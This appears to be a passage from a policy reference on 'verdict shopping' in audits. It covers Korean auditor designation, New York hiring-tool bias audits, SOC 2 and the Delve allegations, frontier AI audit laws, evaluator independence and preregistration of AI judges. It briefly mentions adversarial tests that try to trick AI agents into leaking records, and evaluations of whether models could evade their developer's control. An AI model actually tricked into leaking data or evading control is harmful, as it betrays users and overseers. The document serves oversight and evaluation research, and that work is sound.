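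In South Korea, the Commission sorts audit firms into four groups by criteria such as staff numbers and ability to pay damages, and only the top group may audit companies with assets of 2 to 5 trillion won (성, 2026, *우수 회계법인에 상위 상장사 감사 허용⋯규정변경 예고*). In July 2026 the Commission proposed letting second-group firms with high quality scores audit these companies too. That would widen the choice of competent auditors, although a high general score does not show that a firm understands shipbuilding or banking.

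### The Korean rules in 2026

The cycle of six years and three years is still in force. The Commission began reconsidering it in 2022 but decided in 2023 to keep it unchanged for three to five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*. One reason was that no company had yet completed a full cycle. In August 2026, about 2,700 companies received instructions to file the information that regulators use to designate auditors, according to 이데일리's *금감원, 감사인 지정자료 제출 안내…2700여곳 대상* (2026).

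The system may not last in this form, because regulators will review it from scratch starting in 2027, according to 이데일리's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026). The newspaper cites research that found large fee increases without confirmed gains in quality. It also reports concern that audit firms will undercut one another once companies can choose their own auditors again.

박 (2026), in *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토*, reports that the Commission planned to review the accounts of companies whose audit hours had fallen sharply, partly because clients were demanding lower fees now that auditors use AI. Fees below the cost of the work were a sign in Gujarat that auditors were skipping measurements, but AI might have made audits cheaper in Korea, so low fees or short hours alone would not show that an audit there was poor. Reviewing the accounts is a better test and the closest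 Korean equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements.

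## New York hiring-tool audits and SOC 2 reports

Gujarat and South Korea took the choice of auditor away from at least some companies. In two newer markets, the company under review still chooses and pays its auditor. New York City requires employers to get bias audits of the software that screens their job applicants, and business customers expect software companies to supply a security report called a SOC 2. Both markets have serious weaknesses, but very little of the evidence concerns verdict shopping.

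### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion. Since July 5, 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

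If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This comparison can miss bias among the highest scores. An employer that interviews only the top-scoring 5% could publish a ratio close to 1 even if nearly everyone it interviews is a man.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.75. But US discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which gives employers a reason not to publish one that low.

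### Choosing the auditor and the data

The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor. Under the city's rules, the auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in either company beyond the audit fee. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules otherwise leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

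Even so, a lenient auditor helps an employer less here than it would help a company facing a going-concern opinion, because two auditors with the same data should calculate the same ratio. The choice of data leaves more room to influence the result. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they encountered while building audit software for this law.

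City guidance lets a vendor give the auditor pooled data from several employers. The table shows the possible effect of pooling, using two invented employers that use the same tool.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 260 of 500 (52%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 1.18 |

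In the pooled data, women are selected most often and men have an impact ratio of 0.85. Employer A can publish that result as long as it contributed its own data, even though its tool selects women at half the rate of men. Combining different jobs at one employer can hide a disparity in the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not separating ratios for individual positions from ratios for the whole pool.

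The law also only requires employers to publish a summary of their most recent audit. An employer that dislikes its first result could commission a second audit on data from a different period and publish only the second. The published summary would not reveal this verdict shopping.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

An employer can avoid the audit if its tool falls outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached another way. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision and the interview and work history 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally.

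The employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to publish it. Few employers assign exact weights to the factors in a hiring decision, so an employer whose recruiters see a score next to each CV can say that the score is just one factor among several. An outsider would have to watch the recruiters at work to know whether that was true.

### What the two reviews found

For their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers' websites for compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and the required notices from 13 (about 3%). The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the absence of a published audit, since the employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is not covered.

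Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Verdict shopping would produce that pattern, but so would fair tools, or employers with low ratios not publishing their audits. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many audits employers had commissioned and the results of the unpublished ones.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, his auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's own agency had found one. These violations are unconfirmed and some may involve the same company, but the gap suggests that the agency was missing most of what it should have caught.

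DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

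Neither review documents verdict shopping. The 2024 study found that many employers had not published audits but could not establish why, and the Comptroller found probable violations that the city had missed. Employers may have avoided falling within the law's scope, which could explain much of the non-publication, but nobody has measured this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

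I suspect there is little verdict shopping under this law, because it is easier for an employer worried about its ratio to publish nothing. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of use, or more than $500,000 a year, but they deter employers only if the city is likely to notice the omission.

### How SOC 2 reports work

A SOC 2 report describes a company's controls over its customers' data and gives an accountant's opinion on them. For example, a company might end employees' access to customer records on the day they leave. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant may assess only the design of the controls, or also whether they worked over a period of months. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many business customers won't sign a contract without one.

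Only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) can sign a SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that the report is an examination, though people often call it a certification, and that it is meant to provide as much assurance as an audit of financial statements. Unlike those audits, SOC 2 reports are not normally public, and a company that drops its SOC 2 auditor has no equivalent of Form 8-K to file. Researchers therefore lack the data to apply Lennox's test to this market.

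Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for the examination. Their tools connect to a company's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves the accountant from sorting through screenshots. Most vendors are not CPA firms and can't sign reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms and send customers to them. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, these firms are often small, sometimes with overseas operations, and the vendors may promise results in weeks or even hours.

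Referrals from a vendor give an auditor a reason to avoid unfavourable reports. Suppose an accounting firm gets 200 clients a year from one vendor and charges each $3,000. If it gives one client an unfavourable report, losing that client's $3,000 would matter little, but the vendor could send the other 199 elsewhere. The vendor can in effect shop on behalf of all its customers, and a customer that accepts the recommended auditor may not know this has happened.

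Ethics guidance from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, addresses several of these pressures. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about depending on one vendor for referrals, letting the vendor set deadlines or the examination fee, and signing contracts that stop them from reporting problems to the client. It also says advertising a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules. Such a promise should also worry people who read the SOC report, because they learn nothing from a pass if the auditor passes everyone.

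The AICPA has also changed its peer reviews, in which accountants check other firms' work. In May 2026 it told reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, where the risk looks high, reviewers may select about five engagements from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests. Clients with different systems should not all need the same tests, so this should catch auditors who copy their reports. This check is weaker than Gujarat's repeat measurements because it compares the auditors' files without retesting the clients' controls.

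### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up selling compliance software, of going much further than sending customers to easy auditors. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, says the author works for a former customer and investigated with people from other client companies after someone leaked a spreadsheet of draft audit reports. The main allegations are that:

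- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence.
- It supplied customers with ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- More than 99% of its customers over six months went to one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.
- When customers complained about an auditor, Delve switched to another that was no better.

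Delve denies the accusations. Its founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor", fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve said that it had "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors issue the final opinions, according to Infinity Compliance. It said the reports were similar because they used standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It also said that customers could choose their own auditors, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

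These answers don't establish who did the testing, which is the central question. An auditor can sign a report that someone else wrote, and a customer who is free to choose an auditor may still take the firm it is offered. Similar reports don't prove fraud either, because templates are common in this market. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, since they should show what each auditor examined and when.

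DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. The admission makes the account somewhat more believable, but the company's conduct also gives DeepDelver a reason to blame Delve.

Infinity Compliance reports that Delve later offered customers free re-audits and a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and several customers said they were moving to competitors. For *Doomsday for Delve*, Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 customers named in the original post, and none of the handful that replied defended the company. Dropping Delve was a business decision made quickly and under public pressure, not a finding of fraud. The allegations were still unproven on May 21, 2026, when Chio (2026), who heads another compliance company, discussed the case in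 *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*.

Even if the allegations are true, most describe fabrication rather than verdict shopping. DeepDelver alleges that there was often no independent verdict, so requiring companies to publish every auditor's opinion would not expose the problem.

### Adding AI tests to SOC 2

A SOC 2 report can show that a company restricts access to its customers' records, but it doesn't normally test whether someone could trick the company's AI agent into revealing those records. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers the behaviour of AI agents. Fieldguide (2026), an audit software maker that obtained AIUC-1 certification, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and tests of the agent at least once a quarter.

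By November 2026, the AICPA and AIUC had announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the offering but warns that better methods do not guarantee credible results if assessors lack expertise or independence. Her firm sells these assessments, so she has an interest in high barriers to entry as well as in good audits. KPMG expects a forthcoming revision of the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI.

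The company still chooses its auditor, but the auditor must be accredited. Schellman was the first accredited firm, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. A shared standard should leave auditors less room to differ than if each designed its own tests. AIUC has mixed incentives because it sells insurance for AI agents as well as certification and auditing. Certifying more agents brings in fees, but insuring an unsafe one could be expensive, which gives AIUC a reason to be strict, at least with the agents it insures.

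Customers can learn little from a published test count alone. A KPMG platform went through more than 900 technical tests for its certification in August 2026 (KPMG, 2026). To judge that result, a customer would need to know how many tests the platform failed, how many failures were allowed, and whether KPMG had sought certification for it before.

Quarterly retesting helps against lucky passes but gives no protection against a consistently lenient judge. The system described earlier, with a true unsafe rate of 8%, passed a single noisy test 6.7% of the time. If it had to pass four independent tests in a row, it would keep its certificate for a year about once in 50,000 tries. But if the company could privately repeat each quarter's test up to ten times and submit the best result, the chance would rise to about 6%.

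The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has added AIUC-1 certifications to its public registry, so customers can check that a certificate is real. They could also check for verdict shopping if the registry recorded failed and abandoned attempts, including those with other auditors.

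## Audits of frontier AI developers under the 2026 laws and agreements

A New York employer can avoid a bias audit by deciding that the law does not cover its software. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, will find that harder under an Illinois law of July 2026, which requires annual audits of the largest of them. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, and six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors. Under all of these laws and promises, the developer still chooses its own auditor and can drop one without having to disclose it.

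### The audit Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had similar safety laws for frontier developers, but neither requires an audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

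The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report with each new model, and avoid misleading statements about the risks or the framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

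A developer can therefore pass the audit with an unsafe model. It writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, which is like writing part of an AI judge's rubric. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards if a model raises a novice's success rate on a laboratory task by 10 percentage points, and another sets the threshold at 30. If both measure an increase of 20 points, only the first must add safeguards, but both can pass.

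The Act makes it easier to see when a developer changes its rubric than when it changes its auditor. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Its report must cover its methods, the people involved, their conflicts of interest and whether the developer "substantially complied", and the lead auditor must sign it. These rules prohibit paying directly for a favourable verdict, but the auditor still hopes to get the contract again next year.

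The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators must have expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies anyway, because the Act exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests. A finding that hackers could steal a model might be both the most important in the report and the easiest to justify redacting.

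Outsiders should at least be able to tell when an audit is missing. From January 2027 large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of the filers. Anyone can then compare that list with the audits on developers' websites. Researchers in New York, by contrast, could not tell which employers the law covered. The maximum penalty for skipping an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

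### What an Illinois audit would not reveal

The duty to publish starts when the developer receives the audit report. If it ends the engagement after seeing an unfavourable draft, it has no final report to publish, and the Act does not require it to tell anyone. It can then hire another auditor for that year. The dismissed auditor has no equivalent of the letter that a public company's former auditor writes under the Form 8-K rules.

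A change of auditor between one completed audit and the next would be easier to spot, because each report includes the lead auditor's signature and a list of the people involved. Unless the developer redacts the names, comparing two years' reports would even show a new lead auditor within the same firm, a change that public companies in the United States do not have to report. The comparison would not show why the change happened.

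Developers can also try out auditors before the duty begins. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit to find and fix problems early. Cooley advises them to review how their audit processes use legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. Both are ordinary legal advice. A trial audit could make a developer safer if it fixes the problems found, but it also shows the developer how strictly a particular firm interprets "substantially complied".

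Suppose a developer's compliance is borderline, and each qualified firm has a 40% chance of finding substantial compliance. If the firms judge independently, three trial audits give the developer a 78% chance of finding at least one firm that will pass it. The chance is lower if the firms tend to agree. The developer can then hire a firm that passed it to do the official audit, and publish a single favourable report. Bond issuers used preliminary ratings in much the same way.

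The Act might limit verdict shopping because it bars a large developer from making materially misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that announced a clean audit after two other firms had found serious breaches could be violating this rule. However, only the attorney general can sue, and would first have to learn about the other two firms.

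The Act's independence rules for auditors do not apply to third-party evaluators who test the models themselves. With each new model, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. But the summaries have to cover only assessments conducted under the developer's framework, so a developer could try an evaluator informally and bring it into the official process only if it liked the results.

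### California's registry and verification organisations

California's two laws regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the state until January 1, 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their services, certifications and standards when they register. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

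The auditor gives its report to the client, which does not have to publish it, and the registry will not list an auditor's clients. Someone who doubts a favourable audit could look up the firm that did it but not find out which firms the developer had used before.

AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois Act:

- An auditor may not review its own work, such as controls it helped the client design.
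- Someone who worked for the client in the past 12 months may not audit matters they had a material role in there.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the client while working on its audit.

Earlier versions of the bill also prohibited auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can now start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who knows that the client often hires its former auditors may be tempted to go easy on it, even if nobody mentions a job during the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

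Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. An unfavourable report would therefore survive even if the client never published it, and a court might later obtain it. If the client ended the engagement before the auditor reached any results, the auditor might have little to keep.

The second law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). The state has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs, which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on changes in its methods, governance and relevant funding, but does not have to report its clients or verdicts. Designation should keep out the weakest auditors, but a developer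 could still shop among the rest.

A developer might hire an auditor to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. Earlier versions of the bill gave developers much stronger protection. One made certification a defence to liability, and a later one presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Dropping these provisions probably reduced the incentive to shop for a verdict, because it made a favourable one less valuable to developers. A developer that relies on an audit in court may also have to answer questions about any others it commissioned.

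Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards future audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". DLA Piper describes a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which large frontier developers would have to be audited by federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The developers would hire these auditors themselves, as in Illinois. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

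### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company monitors its models, an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring and other controls work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

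Desai objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, which AB 1405 would prohibit in the audits the bill covers.

The companies' timetable makes that kind of conflict more likely. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and has until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place. An auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against, and the developer might well ask the auditor to help write one.

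The companies have set no date for finishing the audits, so outsiders will not be able to tell a slow audit from one the developer has abandoned. A company keeps its promise as soon as it hires an auditor, even if the audit is never finished.

The board committee is a more useful safeguard. It receives the external auditor's reports and has to make sure the company fixes the problems, so managers would find it harder to bury an unfavourable report. But the accord does not clearly give the committee the power to appoint the auditor, which a listed company's audit committee has, so managers could still choose the auditor themselves.

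The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit because it is voluntary. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only one that requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

| | Illinois Act | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Voluntary promise |
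| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The client, from registered auditors when the rules apply | The client, if it wants an IVO | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to the result | The client can pay reasonable compensation | The assessed company can pay market rates, but not according to the result | Presumably the developer |
| What does independence mean? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no review of own work, no job talks during the audit | No operational or management dependence on the client, and no control by it over conclusions | Not defined |
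| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details | The state's criteria for IVOs | No promise to publish the audit |
| Must anyone disclose a change of auditor? | No, though yearly reports should show it | No | No | No |
| Must anyone disclose an abandoned engagement or unfavourable draft? | No | No | No | No |

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code normally requires developers of the riskiest models to use independent external evaluators and explain to the EU's AI Office why they chose them. Developers can skip external evaluation if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. The explanation need not cover evaluators that the developer tried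 and dropped.

### The evaluators' own standard

These laws leave a lot to professional standards, so the standards that evaluators write for themselves matter. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. AEF-1 requires that the developer not control the evaluator financially or organisationally, and that the evaluator clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

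In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large loopholes. When he had earlier criticised the Forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. His main complaint is that the checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It omits recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

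One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that assessed Anthropic ahead of its stock-market listing. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. His evidence for the talks is METR's own disclosure section, so METR evidently disclosed more than the checklist question required. In another case, someone who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

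California's AB 1405 would have been stricter. In an audit it covered, the evaluator would have had to end the job talks or leave the project.

Bak-Coleman shows that conflicts existed but does not show that any of them changed a finding. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might also cover some of what the checklist leaves out. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so he is probably right that the checklist should include one about the recent past. The field would lose very little expertise as a result, because disclosing a past job does not disqualify anyone.

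He also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025, would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but still allows Goodfire to assess OpenAI. The Illinois Act would then prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but not OpenAI, because the Act covers only financial interests between the auditor and its client. A competitor's stake would give an evaluator a reason to be harsh, so a developer shopping for a lenient verdict would gain nothing from it.

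Two of his other criticisms bear more directly on leniency. An evaluator's donors may have stakes in AI companies, and AEF-1 does not require anyone to disclose those stakes. An evaluator may also go easy on a developer because it wants access to the next model, and no checklist about present interests can prevent that.

METR has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits, including from OpenAI. Credits are a weaker inducement than a fee because they can't pay salaries. They can still matter a great deal, since testing a leading model thoroughly is expensive and the developer can decline to provide them next time. Readers could better judge the credits' influence if evaluators published their value and who could withdraw them.

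Closing every loophole in AEF-1 would not prevent verdict shopping, because its rules cover a developer's relationship with one evaluator and shopping involves comparing several. As with credit ratings, the published verdict can be too favourable even if every evaluator is honest.

### Why a developer might choose well

Few people know how to test whether a model could help build a weapon or evade its developer's control, and many of them have worked for AI companies. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. He warns that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A developer knows which risks a new model raises and can look for the right specialist. A government agency that drew names from a list might send a cybersecurity firm to assess a biological risk. Such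 mismatches may explain why one Korean study found lower audit quality at companies with assigned auditors.

Evaluators also need access that is hard to compel. They may have to use unreleased models, switch off safeguards and read internal records. The Illinois Act entitles auditors to all reasonably necessary materials, but it lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking or require them to read everything on its premises. These restrictions protect valuable secrets, but a developer could also use them to slow down an auditor it did not want, while giving much more help to one it trusted.

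Speed matters most for tests before a release. An evaluator that already has a contract, security clearance from the developer and working software can start as soon as a model is ready, while an assigned evaluator might still be negotiating access when the model reaches the public. When developers can choose their evaluators, evaluators can also try different methods while nobody yet knows which work best, and a developer can seek a second opinion when it thinks the first is wrong.

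### Why its choice might still be a problem

The need for expertise is a better reason to limit who can do audits than to let developers choose their own auditors. California's IVO criteria, for example, could produce a list of qualified firms from which someone other than the developer would choose. That would work only if the list had enough firms in each specialty.

A developer may trust an evaluator because it protects secrets, or because it has never produced an embarrassing report. Evaluators depend heavily on a few clients, which makes a threat to withdraw access more serious. An evaluator that gets all its income in equal shares from the accord's six signatories would lose a sixth of it if one left, while an accounting firm with 200 equal clients would lose 0.5%. Auditors in Gujarat reported compliance less often under the reforms that stopped the plants they audited from choosing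 and paying them.

The argument from speed hardly applies to the annual Illinois audit, which checks whether a developer has followed its framework and does not have to finish before a release. A state could assign the firm that audits developers' compliance while still letting them choose who tests their new models, but none of the 2026 laws does this.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, which proposes the standard terms of engagement mentioned earlier, also defines four levels of assurance that would make audits easier to compare. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If each audit stated its level, readers could see when a developer had bought a shallower audit than its rivals, or than it had the year before. Standard terms should also make it harder for auditors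 to win clients by offering a narrower scope. A developer could still approach several auditors on identical terms and keep the one whose draft it preferred, unless the terms also required each auditor to report how its engagement ended.

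## How to prevent and detect verdict shopping among AI judges

Anyone who has kept a system's outputs can usually run a rejected AI judge on them and see its verdict. Nobody can do that with a dismissed auditor. The scheme described here relies on this difference. It is this reference's own proposal, drawn from the cases in auditing, credit rating and pollution control. Parts of it exist, but nobody has tried it as a whole. It has four rules:

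- Before testing, the developer registers the judge's version, prompt, rubric, settings and pass threshold.
- The company that hosts the judge, or a third party, logs every run.
- A developer that changes judges publishes a switching disclosure, with its reason and both judges' results on the same outputs.
- For high-stakes verdicts, an independent body draws the judge at random from an approved pool.

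The rules cover only verdicts that other people will rely on, such as a compliance result or a published safety score. A developer could still try as many judges as it liked while building a system.

### Registering the judge before the test

Researchers in medicine and psychology call this preregistration. They commit to a method before collecting data, so that they can't adjust it afterwards to get the result they wanted. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template that also covers AI judges. Adapted to safety verdicts, a registration would contain:

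- the exact version of the judge model, or a digital fingerprint of the file if anyone can download it
- the full prompt and rubric, word for word
- the temperature, the number of runs and the rule for combining them
- what happens when the judge refuses to answer or gives an unreadable verdict
- the rule for drawing test prompts, and the pass threshold
- how many judges and prompts the developer has already tried, and on which outputs.

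A summary of the prompt would not be enough. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts lowered judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points when they graded answers as right or wrong, and that changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points. The last item on the list matters because a developer may have picked the registered prompt from fifteen candidates. Vaccaro does not regard that as misconduct, but readers still need to know about the other fourteen prompts.

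Several groups have made similar proposals about registering evaluation plans in advance. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a six-stage protocol in which evaluators deposit a time-stamped plan, publicly or privately, and later explain any departures from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only to reports that state whether the developer registered in advance what results would have changed its conclusion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before the deployment decision.

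Preregistration seems rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public documentation for 635 benchmarks and found no link to a preregistration for any of them. Their tool reads published documents, so it would miss a private plan, and Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration. Basic settings are often missing too, with temperature absent from 93.9% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined.

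A private registration needs some proof of its date. The developer can publish a hash, a short code computed from the registration file that changes if the file does. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* describes a format for this, and its creator says adoption of such tools is close to zero. A hash alone doesn't stop a developer from registering ten plans, each naming a different judge, and later revealing only the one whose judge gave a pass. The registry would therefore have to count each developer's registrations and publish an outcome for every one, including abandoned ones.

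Developers will sometimes need to amend a plan, such as when a program fails. An amendment is harmless if the developer makes it before seeing any affected result. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) followed its own registration rules and logged 147 amendments. A reader can't check the dates of that many amendments by hand, so the registry should compare them automatically with the log of runs.

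### Registering for a judge that does not exist yet

Preregistration works in medicine because the data don't exist when researchers register. But a developer can run an AI judge privately and register the plan after seeing a result it likes. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration". Their partial remedy is for reviewers to request small changes to the plan, so that the developer can't simply submit a study it has already done.

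Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger remedy. The researcher registers the whole procedure and a set of eligible model families, then runs the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody can have tried in advance.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two labelling tasks with known answers. In the first, models had to classify peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or not, when almost certainly none were. In the second, they had to identify on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for those that produced a false result. On the next model released, the same combination failed to produce it in 73.9% of cases for the first task and 72.7% for the second. After registering their own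 study, they found that six of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model failed to do so on the next one.

Some of those failures probably reflect luck. The calorie task used 100 pairs of days and counted 53% as a false result. A fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, and would usually fall short on the next attempt. Whether a failure came from luck or leniency hardly matters here, because a verdict shopper exploits both.

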